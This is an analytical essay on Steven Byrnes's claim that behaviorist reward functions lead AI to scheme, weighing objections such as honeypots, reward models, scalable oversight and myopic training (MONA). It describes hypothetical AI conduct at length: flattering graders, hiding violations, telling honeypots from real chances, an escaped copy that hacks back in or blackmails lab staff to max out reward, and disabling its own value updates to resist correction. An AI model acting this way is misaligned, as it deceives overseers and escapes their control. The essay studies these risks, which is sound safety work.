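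Byrnes replies that small deceptions often work. An AI that flatters its grader a little, or leaves out a slightly embarrassing detail, usually gets away with it. Who is right seems to depend on the task. A missing caveat in a long technical report is harder to notice than a missing vase, so for an AI that writes reports, there may be no gap. Even where there is a gap, an agent that plans could think of the elaborate deception without first trying the weak one, although it would need some reason to find the idea attractive.

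The last premise concerns an AI that is sure of success, so p is zero and no finite penalty makes a violation unprofitable. But an AI can find escape appealing, other things equal, without wanting to escape all things considered. Somebody who finds a wallet in an empty street might like the money and still hand the wallet in because they care about the owner. The optimistic side of the dialogue similarly says that people like feeling good but would not throw you down an elevator shaft to get a slightly more comfortable chair.

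Byrnes expects no such restraint in the AI because of how he claims its values would change. An AI that at first disliked theft itself would keep finding that unnoticed theft was rewarded, until it disliked only theft that gets noticed. This would take many rewarded violations, so an AI partway through might still turn down an opportunity to escape. His conclusion therefore depends on how far the process goes before the AI becomes capable enough to escape.

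### A helper on the outside

Byrnes also gives a simpler argument that doesn't depend on how the AI learns about getting caught. Reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that get high scores. A copy of the AI on the internet, with plenty of money and computing power, could help the original score higher on almost anything. Byrnes calls this copy a "friend on the outside".

If the AI wants to win video games, a copy of it outside the laboratory can buy computing power to run experiments and hack back in to improve the original. If it wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy can hire human ghostwriters. If it wants the reward signal itself, the copy can blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting the reward to its maximum. Because the copy is useful in all these cases, knowing that the AI's goal is harmless offers little reassurance.

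Byrnes calls this argument "not airtight". It shows that getting a helper would be an effective way to raise the score, but learning algorithms don't usually find the most effective way to do anything, especially in a setting as complicated as the real world. An AI in training would presumably never have escaped before, so it would have to think of the plan and find it attractive without ever having been rewarded for escaping. Byrnes's account of small violations gives a reason it might, so each argument makes up for a weakness in the other.

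The copy would also have to keep helping the original. This is plausible if the AI wants something to happen in the world, such as a cure for a disease, because a copy would want the same thing. It is less plausible if the AI wants a high score for its own work, because the copy might then want a high score for the copy's work and have no obvious reason to spend its money on the original. Byrnes doesn't specify what the AI in the laboratory would want the resources for, so it is unclear which case applies.

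### Three attitudes to human feedback

When Byrnes began the dialogue, his pessimistic side made a bolder argument, that the AI would want reward itself, or whatever produces it, and would seize the source. In his example, a machine gives you a delicious cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. You would want the cookies without coming to care about clouds, and you would break into the machine to take them if you could. By the same reasoning, an AI rewarded for being helpful would ignore helpfulness and grab the reward button.

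Optimists point out that value attaches to the cookie because it is visible and comes just before the pleasure. Designers could avoid giving the AI anything similar. Suppose the AI writes an email and presses send. The overseers pause the AI, read and score the email, and then restart the AI with the reward going directly into its learning system. From the AI's point of view, the reward immediately follows sending the email, and there is no button or frowning face for the value to attach to. Sending a good email would feel satisfying the way swallowing food does when you are hungry.

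Byrnes also gave up the pessimistic side's assumption that an AI that explored every possibility would end up wanting only reward. Suppose that an agent earns the most reward by recharging its batteries under certain conditions, and that after unlimited exploration it always does so. It may want reward, or it may just want to recharge its batteries under those conditions. It behaves the same way in both cases, as long as nothing in its surroundings lets it seize the reward directly. Byrnes still believes that an agent that tried wireheading would get hooked, but he no longer claims that a behaviorist reward must make an agent want to wirehead before it has tried.

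This left him with three attitudes the AI might have toward human feedback. With explicit concern, it thinks about how people will judge its actions and wants them to judge favorably. With implicit concern, it never thinks about the judges, but its likes and dislikes happen to match what they can detect. With no concern, or too little to affect its decisions, it cares about other things, such as helping people or following rules.

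Byrnes thinks an absence of concern is implausible because of the third premise. Whenever the overseers make a mistake, an idea such as "being helpful" predicts the wrong reward, and an idea closer to how people actually judge predicts the right one. Over many cases, value moves to the more accurate idea. He thinks explicit concern is possible but avoidable, because designers can hide the grading, as in the email example. He therefore considers implicit concern the best case.

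An AI with implicit concern might dislike, in Byrnes's phrase, "cheating in an externally legible way". If it filed expenses, for example, it would be averse to receipts with the wrong date or totals that don't add up, without ever having thought about auditors. It would have no objection to a perfect forgery. An AI with explicit concern would like the perfect forgery too, and it might also think of bribing or threatening the auditor. Implicit concern is better in that respect, but the AI would still be attracted to hidden violations, and Byrnes calls even this best case "very bad".

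He also thinks that implicit concern may become explicit, since the AI would probably notice the pattern in its own preferences. In a footnote to *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he definitely expects an explicit desire to impress the graders. But his argument there doesn't depend on this, and it allows for an AI that sincerely wants to write a good scientific paper.

### What Byrnes has changed and what he leaves out

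Byrnes was once more hopeful that punishment could work. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he considers catching an AI in failed plots and punishing it, while somehow making sure it learns to dislike plotting, not just getting caught. He calls this at least "a plausible direction towards a plan". By July 2025 he had concluded that it wouldn't work for the AIs he has in mind, and that staged temptations were useful as a check but not for giving an AI good motives.

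Byrnes also weakened parts of the July post after readers objected. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed him on how time limits on rewards and better overseers might prevent scheming. Byrnes then gave less emphasis to the smooth path from sycophancy to scheming, and conceded that AI assistants might keep a similarly powerful AI from going too far along it. After a comment from Jeremy Gillen, he corrected a sentence that wrongly implied that an AI unable to form complicated preferences could not be dangerous. He kept the post's opening claim that behaviorist reward functions are "all doomed" to lead to scheming eventually, but his reasoning supports only the weaker claim that scheming should be expected unless something specific prevents it.

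The claim is also limited to what the AI would want. Byrnes doesn't argue that the AI would get an opportunity to escape, or feel confident enough to try. An AI that never finds an opportunity still counts as scheming, so good behavior would not refute the claim, which makes it hard to test. He also leaves aside the ultimate goals of the AI in the laboratory. He expects it would want to kill its programmers and users, but he doesn't argue for this, because an AI that wants to launch coups on the other side of the world is bad enough to make his point.

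In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he writes that large language models differ profoundly from the brain-like AGI he is worried about. He thinks the argument would apply equally to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. When he wrote the July post, he didn't think language models' abilities came mostly from that source.

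This argument comes from forum posts, and no experiment or formal proof supports it. Byrnes explains that when one side of the dialogue concedes a point, this means only that he stopped believing the point, and that other people may have good reasons to still believe it. He adds that the two sides share many assumptions that other alignment researchers would reject.

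## Whether better supervision defeats the argument

Byrnes's argument depends on overseers missing some violations, so an obvious response is to help them catch more. Overseers could set traps for the AI, train a second network to judge it, or use other AIs as assistants. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix AIs that lie to their customers.

### Punishing the AI in honeypots

A honeypot is a staged opportunity to misbehave. For example, overseers might leave what looks like an unguarded internet connection and see whether the AI copies itself out. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes considers two ways this might help. First, an AI that can't tell a staged opportunity from a real one may leave both alone, even if it wants to escape. He sets this aside because his claim is only about what the AI wants, though he expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell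 the difference. Second, overseers might punish the AI whenever it takes the bait, hoping it stops wanting to escape, but Byrnes thinks this would fail.

In his example, which he added in December 2025, a man tries to escape from prison a few times, and the guards catch him and punish him harshly. Later, a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside is about to take the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Nobody expects the man to sit in the empty prison until the police come to lock him up again, as he would if the punishments had removed his wish to escape.

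Byrnes explains this by giving the AI two concepts of breaking a rule, one for getting away with it, which seems good, and one for getting caught, which seems bad. An AI that falls for a honeypot concludes that it put this opportunity under the wrong concept. Similarly, someone who likes good scones and buys a lousy one learns only that this scone was lousy. They still like good scones, and will look harder at the next one before buying it. The honeypot changes the AI's beliefs about the world without changing its desires.

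But both examples start with an existing desire. The prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, and the scone buyer has eaten good scones. An AI that has never escaped has no such experience, so its desire to escape has to come from smaller violations that nobody noticed.

The invented figures for crude and subtle violations can also illustrate the effect of a honeypot. In that example, "violation" had a value of −8.9 and "unlogged" a value of +9.68, so the AI expected 0.78 from an unlogged violation. Suppose it now finds what seems to be an unlogged way to copy itself out, and "copying myself out" starts with a value of 0. The AI expects 0.78, takes the opportunity and gets −10. If the three cues share the error of −10.78 equally, each loses about 3.59. Further training on ordinary violations soon restores the first two values, but "copying myself out" stays at −3.59. The AI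 now expects −2.81 from a real opportunity and turns it down. An AI that recognizes every honeypot never gets the penalty because it never tries to copy itself out during a test, so it still expects 0.78 from a real opportunity.

A learner could therefore come to dislike escape itself if the honeypots fool it. Byrnes would probably reject this arithmetic for a capable AI, because it adds up the values of separate parts of a thought. He writes in *Self-dialogue* that escaping unnoticed and escaping clumsily would seem as different to the AI as tofu and feta, so a penalty for one would teach it nothing about the other. But his argument also requires the AI to extend its liking for unnoticed flattery to unnoticed escape, and an unnoticed escape seems more like a clumsy escape than like unnoticed flattery. Both claims can be true only if the AI classifies its actions mainly by whether anybody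 would notice them. Byrnes expects this of an AI whose rewards depend heavily on getting caught, but there is less reason to expect it of an AI whose rewards depend mostly on how well it did its work.

The optimistic side of the dialogue suggests using honeypots early, while the AI is too weak to recognize them. The AI would learn to dislike escape, and by the time it could tell a trap from a real opportunity, it would not want to escape. The pessimistic side replies that the overseers would still miss many smaller violations, which would teach the AI that unnoticed violations are good. The reply is right about premise 2, because honeypots don't catch violations that nobody staged. It is unclear whether the lesson from those violations would outweigh an early dislike of escape, and the prisoner example doesn't settle it.

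### Learning the reward from labeled examples

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. A reward model, like those that score chatbots' answers, does the first task. An optimist might hope that, with enough labeled examples, the reward model would also correctly judge cases nobody labeled.

Byrnes replies that an AI able to fool a person can also fool a network trained to predict that person's judgments. He thinks the network is probably easier to fool, because trained classifiers often give strange outputs on inputs unlike their training examples, and reinforcement learning will find and exploit these. In his example, an AI enjoys movies of happy people because they happen to trigger its reward function, so it starts making its own. While adjusting the settings in a video editor, it finds that an odd texture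 makes the movie extremely pleasing to watch on a loop. The texture has nothing to do with happy people, but the reward model scores it abnormally high.

The optimistic side objects that the AI was not looking for errors, because it plans using its value function, which has not learned to value textures the AI has never seen. Byrnes accepts this but thinks the AI will drift toward errors anyway. Suppose it aims for a movie that scores 1.0 and accidentally makes one that scores 1.1. It now values the accidental version more, so it aims for that next time, misses slightly again, and perhaps gets 1.2. Accidents are as likely to lower the score as to raise it, but the AI repeats only the ones that raise it, so it can move toward the reward model's worst errors without looking for them.

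This account is convincing for errors the AI can reach by small steps, each scoring a little higher. An error surrounded by low scores would be much harder to find by accident. Replacing the reward model with a person would remove the strange textures, but the AI could then exploit human weaknesses, again through flattery and, Byrnes warns, perhaps by forcing people to say they are pleased.

Engineers who train chatbots already have a partial remedy: limiting how far training can change the model. Without such a limit, Byrnes says, a chatbot may end up printing "bean bean bean", which is useless but harmless. He argues that the same limit would prevent a brain-like AI from learning to do anything impressive, since it would get its abilities from reinforcement learning.

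Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of anything unfamiliar. The AI would then avoid odd textures, but it would also avoid new ideas, which are largely why people would want a powerful AI. Byrnes considers this unacceptable. His objection is good against a fixed penalty, which applies equally to a new kind of battery and a new way of cheating.

### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

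A commenter under Byrnes's post proposes a penalty that can shrink. The reward function would estimate both how good an outcome is, μ, and how unsure it is about that, σ, and would pay

r = μ − kσ

with k = 5 as a rule of thumb. A familiar plan with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 gets 0.5. A bold new plan with μ = 5 and σ = 1 gets 0, so the AI prefers the familiar one. But a small, safe experiment might reduce the new plan's σ to 0.3 while leaving μ at 5, and the plan would then get 3.5. The AI therefore has a reason to investigate new ideas cautiously before acting on them, whereas a fixed penalty would simply rule them out.

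The margin corrects for what Smith and Winkler, in a 2006 paper that the commenter cites, call the optimizer's curse. An AI that chooses the best-looking of many plans tends to choose one whose value it has overestimated. If 100 plans are equally good and the AI's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking plan will seem better than it is by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. With a million plans, the average overestimate is about 4.9 standard deviations, so a margin of 5σ is sensible if the errors are independent and the estimate of σ is accurate.

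Subtracting a margin for uncertainty doesn't help with the errors that matter most to Byrnes, however. Suppose graders have scored thousands of reports and consistently prefer slightly flattering ones. The reward model estimates 1.0 for a flattering report and 0.8 for a candid one, with σ = 0.02 for both. Subtracting a margin of 5σ gives 0.9 and 0.7, so the flattering report still scores higher. More labels make this slightly worse, because they reduce σ and so raise the reward for flattery toward 1.0. Here σ measures doubt about what the graders would say, which is small. The margin would also have to include doubt about whether the graders are right, and the only way to estimate that is to check some of their judgments by a better method.

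A common way to estimate σ is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. This has the same weakness, since models that learned from the same graders may all make the same mistake and agree perfectly. Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of their 2023 paper on the method (listed in the *'AI safety' tag* bibliography on Gwern Branwen's website) that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. The commenter calls this form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a bad guide once somebody optimizes for it, "a solved problem" in statistics. That may be fair for random errors in an estimate, but it is much too strong for mistakes that the graders share.

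### Overseers who improve along with the agent

In 2022, Paul Christiano wrote that he was most optimistic about training an agent only on a reward function that gets smarter as the agent does. Byrnes says he doesn't really know what Christiano meant, but guesses that the idea is for AI assistants to help people catch sneaky behavior.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes Christiano's approach more fully. The overseers train the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as they ask for, much as a company must explain its expenses to a tax auditor. They check a random sample of these explanations very thoroughly and punish the agent severely if any seem subversive.

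Random checks help because the AI can't predict them. If overseers examine 5 percent of actions and always recognize a violation when they examine one, the chance of catching any violation is at least 5 percent, however subtle it is. By the earlier formula, any penalty above 19 is then enough. But if the thorough check misses some kinds of violation, the chance of catching those may still be close to zero. The agent's explanations are also visible behavior, so a behaviorist reward for good explanations would reward explanations that satisfy the auditor. According to the FAQ, the method works only to the extent that the explanations reflect the agent's actual thinking.

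In David Silver and Rich Sutton's proposal for grounded rewards, which Byrnes discusses in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the reward function would also change over time, as the system adjusted its combination of measurements according to how satisfied the user was. Silver suggests that an AI making too many paperclips would notice people's distress and change course. Byrnes compares the set of possible combinations to a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every available reward function leads to a dangerous AI, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. The AI could also force or trick people into giving good feedback. Christiano's version is more promising because it improves the overseers' judgment, not just their information about what the user says.

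Byrnes first rejected AI assistants for two reasons. They would be imperfect, so the AI would still learn which violations they missed, and someone would have to train them first, so they would be scheming too. Rohin Shah objected to both. He wrote that assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which he called a much lower bar than perfection but still quite a high one. He also accused Byrnes of assuming that a hostile AI has "perfect capabilities" while any AI on the overseers' side must have flaws.

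On the second point, Shah answered that the process can start with a human, who is not scheming. The human oversees the training of a first AI, which then helps the human oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. He had in mind iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal in which a person with AI assistants can do more than the person alone, and a new AI learns to match what the team can do. Shah didn't claim this would clearly work, and said it could go wrong in many ways.

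Shah is right that overseers don't have to be perfect. In the earlier example, a violation earned +1 if nobody noticed it and −10 if somebody did. If the overseers missed half of all violations at random, the average reward for a violation would be −4.5. Even if they missed nine out of ten, it would be −0.1, and the AI would learn to avoid violations although it usually got away with them. It would learn to like unnoticed violations only if it could recognize them by some sign, such as a missing log. Byrnes's reply that the assistants won't be "100% perfect" therefore doesn't answer the objection. He would need to argue that the assistants' mistakes will follow a pattern that the AI can learn.

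Errors in supervision will probably follow patterns, at least at first, because people's mistakes do. Graders like to hear that they are right, and they get tired near the end of a long technical report. But an assistant as capable as the agent could learn the same patterns and tell the overseers where to look harder, so violations that exploit those patterns would earn less reward. One commenter compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fakes while another learns to detect them. These networks are hard to train because one often gets too far ahead of the other, and the commenter asked how anyone would notice if the agent got too far ahead.

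Shah's charge of a double standard is partly fair. In Byrnes's argument, even an imperfect AI can succeed by finding one kind of violation that reliably goes unnoticed, while the overseers have to find every such kind before it shapes what the AI wants. That gives the AI an advantage, but the overseers choose what it works on, can inspect its record as often as they like, and can punish it for violations they discover much later.

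Byrnes conceded that Shah had made "a valid counterargument" to what he wrote, though he said he rejected Shah's picture for other reasons. He rewrote the passage the next day and again at the end of July 2025. He granted that assistants might keep the AI from going too far toward serious deception, and left only a short remark in brackets about the worry that the assistants would scheme too.

He kept the claim that the AI would still want to escape. His comparison with the child who wants to go to outer space was a reply to Shah. The assistants might prevent an escape, as parents can keep a child off a rocket, but he thinks they couldn't stop the AI from wanting to escape if it were sure of getting away with it. But the comparison assumes that the AI has already enjoyed something like escape, as the child enjoys the height every time he climbs a hill. If the assistants' mistakes were rare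 and unpredictable, the AI would have no equally reliable experience to generalize from.

Shah's step-by-step process could also fail if mistakes accumulate. If the first AI learns to like a few unnoticed violations, it may not report similar ones by the second. Whether such faults grow or shrink with each generation depends on how much better each team of overseers is than the one before, which neither Shah nor Byrnes estimates.

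A more general reason for hope is that judging work is often easier than producing it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this a very general principle and applies it to alignment research, the study of how to make AIs do what people want. It aims only to align an AI just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. Byrnes agrees that most people can judge an umbrella without knowing how to make one. But he thinks alignment research is an exception, because researchers have disagreed about it for years, so many of them must have found incorrect arguments convincing. An AI rewarded for persuading them might learn to write persuasive arguments that are wrong. The principle seems weakest when the work's producer has deliberately hidden its faults.

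### Why profit would fix the faults people can see

AI companies lose money when their products lie and cheat, so they have a reason to stop it. Byrnes calls their method "the usual agent debugging loop". They train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its designers could instead reward the boat for passing markers along the course, or remove the targets it kept hitting.

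Byrnes thinks this method explains how researchers have done so much with reinforcement learning without solving specification gaming. It fails when an agent can anticipate being switched off and plan for it. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an AI that expects its programmers to change its goals will plan for that, perhaps by behaving well until it has copied itself somewhere safe. The programmers wouldn't see any problem to fix.

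Byrnes expects the loop to hide the warning signs as well. If an AI tried to conceal something dangerous and failed, the company would presumably train it until the behavior disappeared, consider the problem solved and carry on, though the training might only have taught the AI to conceal things better. He therefore thinks the lies told by OpenAI's o3 model are not evidence for or against scheming, because they were obvious and companies know how to remove obvious faults.

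A commenter on his post about the era of experience argues that the profit motive might push companies to solve specification gaming. Suppose a company sets a million AIs to work on improving AI, and they learn to write papers that look good but contain false results. The company's progress would stop until somebody found a general remedy, which might also make the AIs safe.

Byrnes answers that the company could tell an AI to earn a billion dollars and reward it only after the money had arrived and the accounts had been checked. It could also undo the training from any reward it later regretted. The AI would have to learn from rare, late rewards, but he expects this of any AI that deserves to be called general. The commenter objects that keeping people involved loses most of the value of automation. That seems wrong if a person only has to press a button once at the end.

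Delaying the reward would do more for safety than Byrnes acknowledges, because some deceptions that fool a grader on the first day come to light within a year. It would be less effective at catching violations that harm people outside the company. An AI that made part of its billion dollars through an untraced theft would get the same reward as one that earned it all honestly, and the company would have no commercial reason to look further.

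Byrnes expected companies to correct o3's dishonesty "in the very near future", without needing any new ideas. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that this was too optimistic. It reports that AIs often oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement, and sloppy work is very different from a plan to escape. But it is some evidence for premise 2, because overseers also find larger and more difficult tasks the hardest to check.

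## Whether the way agents learn defeats the argument

Suppose overseers do miss some violations, in a pattern the AI could learn. The AI will come to want hidden violations only if its learning process assigns value to them (premise 3) and extends that value to much larger plots (premise 4). Several researchers think that learning doesn't work this way, or that designers could prevent it from doing so.

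### Whether agents want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the common description of reinforcement learning agents as trying to maximize their reward is usually mistaken. He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. The robot is presumably thinking about trash at the time, so the reward strengthens habits of thought such as "if there is trash in view, pick it up". The robot may later work out that the button causes its rewards, but no reward has ever followed a thought about the button, so it has no learned desire to press it. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would teach it to keep pressing the button and neglect the trash.

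Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without finishing its task to finishing its task without reward. One argument for expecting such agents is that training selects for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans don't care mainly about that.

A note from 2023 limits the essay to "model-free" training methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without using a world model to plan. Byrnes's AI does plan, so the essay doesn't strictly apply to it. The claim also has exceptions among model-free methods, but in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen describes a simple network for which it holds. The network chooses between two slot machines and learns always to play the left one, which pays. If somebody swaps the machines, it keeps playing the left one until further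 training slowly changes its habit, because it learned to play the left machine rather than to seek reward.

By contrast, a network that remembers its recent rewards, and whose training included many swaps, changes machines after a few losses with no further training. Suppose the good machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and the network treats a swap as a 1-in-1,000 event. Each loss is four times as likely after a swap, so five losses in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵ = 1,024. A swap is then slightly more likely than not, and the network changes machines. In this case, model-free training has produced a system that pursues reward.

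Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine and decision-making, argues in the same thread that any smart enough planner will pursue reward, because it chooses whatever it estimates will bring the most reward. Another participant replies that very rational people often forgo reward when it conflicts with what they value most. The reply fits Byrnes's model better, because in that model the estimates attach to particular thoughts, such as a friend being safe, and the agent never has to think about reward.

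If Turner is right, an AI won't automatically want to seize its reward signal. That would refute the bold claim Byrnes first made and later gave up, but not the claim he kept. Suppose the robot's trainer judges its work by looking at the floor, and the robot sweeps some trash under a rug. The trainer presses the button, which strengthens whatever thoughts led the robot to the rug. Byrnes makes a similar point in reply to a reader who cited Turner. He expects the AI to learn to value seeming to complete its task, while Turner expects it to value completing the task.

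Turner's account makes premise 4 less likely. The robot may have been thinking only about rugs, in which case the reward would make it like rugs. It would come to like deception only if it was thinking about what the trainer could see. Turner has since become less confident that training won't strengthen thoughts about reward itself. He now accepts that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so they could have such thoughts from the start.

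### The cookie machine and the hidden button

What an agent learns to want also depends on what it can perceive just before the reward. In Byrnes's cookie machine story, with a discount of 0.9, the sight of the cookie settles at a value of 1 and the sight of the cloud at 0.9. The cloud has this value only because a cookie follows it. If clouds stopped bringing cookies and the learning rate were 0.5, the cloud's value would halve each time one passed, from 0.9 to 0.45 and then to 0.225.

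The optimistic side of Byrnes's dialogue answers with a different thought experiment, in which somebody has secretly put a device in your brain's reward system. They watch you through a one-way mirror and press a button whenever you look at a wispy cloud. Nothing you can perceive comes between looking and the reward, so looking at clouds gets the full value of 1. The pessimistic side adds that you would like looking at clouds without caring whether clouds exist, just as people like resting their heads on soft pillows but don't care about pillows they can't use.

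Later the person comes out from behind the mirror and tells you about the device. The news changes your world model but not your value function, so you would still want to look at clouds. Byrnes is sure this desire wouldn't vanish at once, but less sure it would last forever. You would have no established desire to grab the button, because you had never noticed it just before getting a reward.

The pessimistic side gives two more examples. A smoker learns that e-cigarettes would be just as satisfying as cigarettes, cheaper and less harmful, and switches. Somebody who enjoys a massage chair gets a button that produces the same feeling directly in the brain, and doesn't mind which they use. But each person still gets a feeling they already liked. The feeling of a massage lasts as long as the massage does, so it takes most of the credit and leaves little for the chair, much as in blocking. These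 people would accept a new source of something they value, which is different from wanting reward with no feeling attached. The pessimistic side concedes this about the massage chair.

An AI that can see a person reaching for a reward button is like someone who can see the cookie. Byrnes expects the AI to want the button, and perhaps to force the person to press it. Hidden grading, as in the email example, works like the hidden button.

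But graders still make mistakes when the grading is hidden. Suppose the person behind the mirror can't tell a real cloud from a well-painted one and presses the button for both. You would come to enjoy good forgeries and be bored by clumsy ones, without knowing anything about the person. The hidden-button story therefore refutes the idea that an AI must want to seize its reward, but it doesn't affect premise 3.

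### Avoiding experiences that would change the AI

An agent also has some control over what it learns to want, because it can avoid experiences that would change its desires, as people do when they refuse ever to try an addictive drug. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Turner makes a similar point about the proofs that certain reinforcement learning methods eventually find the best policy. If these proofs applied to people, learning would force everyone to become a drug addict. But they assume that the agent tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon die.

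An AI that disliked deceiving its overseers could avoid unnoticed deception in the same way. In the earlier example, subtle violations earned an average reward of 0.78. If early training led the AI to value them at −2 and it never tried one, the value would stay at −2 regardless of the reward they would earn. But with a learning rate of 0.5, two accidental violations that earned the average reward would raise the value to −0.61 and then to 0.085, and the AI would begin to seek out more. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take 127 such accidents to make the value positive.

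Byrnes thinks the AI would have such accidents early. To protect good motives, it would need to already have them, understand how training changes it, and recognize a dangerous experience in advance. He doubts that the AI would ever have motives that generalize well while it was also capable enough to protect them, because its overseers would have been rewarding small violations from the start.

He also thinks the path to serious deception is too gradual for the AI to avoid easily. How much this matters depends on the limit the AI sets for itself. Suppose it begins by saying only things it is certain of, and refuses to go more than five percentage points below the lowest confidence it is used to. Ten steps would take it to 50 percent, where its claims are as likely to be false as true. An AI with a fixed limit of 95 percent would stop after one step. People keep to fixed limits, such as not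 drinking at all, but it helps if the limit is clear.

Paul Christiano argues that there is a "crisp" difference between corrigible and incorrigible behavior, where a corrigible AI is one that helps people understand and correct it. He expects small attempts to hide information from overseers to fail, as with the half-hidden broken vase. The optimistic side of the dialogue bases a plan on this difference. The overseers would judge the AI accurately while it was weak, and the AI would learn to stay corrigible. Once it was smart enough to understand the danger, it would avoid incorrigible behavior on its own.

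Byrnes replies that the clear line is between motives. Sincerely wanting the overseers to know what is going on is very different from not wanting it, but the resulting behavior may differ by a single missing caveat, and a behaviorist reward depends only on what the AI does. He adds that whenever gaming the score differs from doing what people want, the gaming is by definition both incorrigible and rewarded. That is true, but it leaves open how often the two differ and how gradual the path between them is.

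An AI could still use a line between motives in its own thinking. It could ask itself "Am I leaving this out so that they won't notice?", which usually has a yes-or-no answer even when the omission is trivial. But the AI would already have to care about the answer, and a behaviorist reward won't teach it to. So Christiano's line and incomplete exploration make scheming less likely but don't refute Byrnes's claim. They would help most if the AI got good motives from some other source before the rewards began.

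The optimistic side also suggests that an AI with access to its own program could switch off the updates to its value function, which would preserve whatever it wanted at the time. But an AI that already liked hidden violations could do the same to stop its overseers from correcting it.

### Simpler rules and unused plots

"Follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", and learning systems often favor simple patterns, so an AI might learn the simpler rule. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes replies that existing systems learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions help predict reward. MuZero, for example, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue. Byrnes thinks simplicity could decide between the two rules if the AI had no evidence either way, but this AI has seen that violations are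 rewarded when nobody notices.

An exception makes a rule more complex, which lowers its initial probability only once, but each rewarded violation adds evidence for the exception. Suppose the longer rule starts out 1,000 times less likely than the shorter one, and each rewarded violation is twice as likely under the longer rule. Ten rewarded violations then multiply its odds by 1,024, making it slightly more likely than the shorter rule.

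Pac-Man is an easier case than supervision, though, because a ghost's color is on the screen, while a supervised AI has to predict whether a person will notice something. A weak AI might find this too hard and settle for the simple rule, at least until it learned more about its overseers. Official rules in a real workplace are also long and full of exceptions, so "do nothing they would catch and object to" might be simpler. Simplicity therefore makes premise 3 less likely to hold for weak AIs and for rare violations, but gives little protection otherwise.

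Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections in the direction that improves its score. AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the related argument that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would take apart the circuits wasting effort on that planning and turn them into circuits that improve performance.

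The pessimistic side of the dialogue first answers that networks retain a lot of knowledge they rarely use. A language model can remember that Warroad, Minnesota, has a street called Waters of the Dancing Sky Scenic Byway, even after billions of training examples in which the name was useless. The optimistic side replies, fairly, that the street name is inactive nearly all the time, while an AI that thought through its murder plot before answering every question would waste computation each time.

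Byrnes's better answer is that an AI can scheme without constantly plotting. It could behave well out of habit and think about deception only when it noticed an opportunity. People never think of shredding the cash in their wallets, but a capable AI would sooner or later think of escaping. People can also keep a secret desire for years while thinking about other things.

The rewards would also preserve the desire, because gradient descent keeps whatever raises the score and, on Byrnes's account, unnoticed violations raise it. Belrose and Pope's argument makes it less likely that an AI would have an elaborate plot that never affected its rewards, but it doesn't refute the claim that the AI would like the idea of escaping once it thought of it.

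### Rewards that arrive within a limited time

Rohin Shah objected in the comments under Byrnes's post that any reward depends on what the AI did over some limited period, T. Training should make an AI want to seize power secretly only insofar as doing so increases its reward within T, which is currently fairly short. If an AI's tasks last a day and an escaped copy would need a month to earn any useful money, escaping would add nothing to the AI's reward and would take time away from its work, so training would, if anything, discourage it.

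Byrnes answers that a planning agent isn't limited to the time scale of its past rewards. His ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan, though no reward has taught the boy that such plans succeed. The boy can imagine the career, and it seems good to him, so the plan that leads to it seems good too.

This shows that long plans are possible after short rewards, not that they are likely. An AI that wants a good score for today's report has no use for a copy of itself that will be rich next month, but an AI that wants to see a famous theorem proved might. Short tasks probably make short-term desires more common. Byrnes worries that a training setup meant to produce only short-term desires might also produce long-term ones. Shah agreed that this could happen, but said it would justify concluding that scheming "might happen", not that these reward functions are "doomed". Byrnes accepted the point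 and moved the worry to a footnote.

Another commenter expects T to grow to one year or even ten, because many of the most valuable tasks depend on long-term memory and are hard to split into short pieces. If so, Shah's objection would weaken as AIs became more capable. For now, the objection is a reason to think scheming is less likely, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's claim.

### Training on one step at a time

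Developers could also limit deliberately how far back rewards reach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper on which Shah is the senior author, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + V(s′)

which is the immediate reward plus all the reward it can expect later. With MONA, it learns to maximize

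r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's own judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge whether the action seems like a good idea, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can therefore still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. Both rewards are behaviorist.

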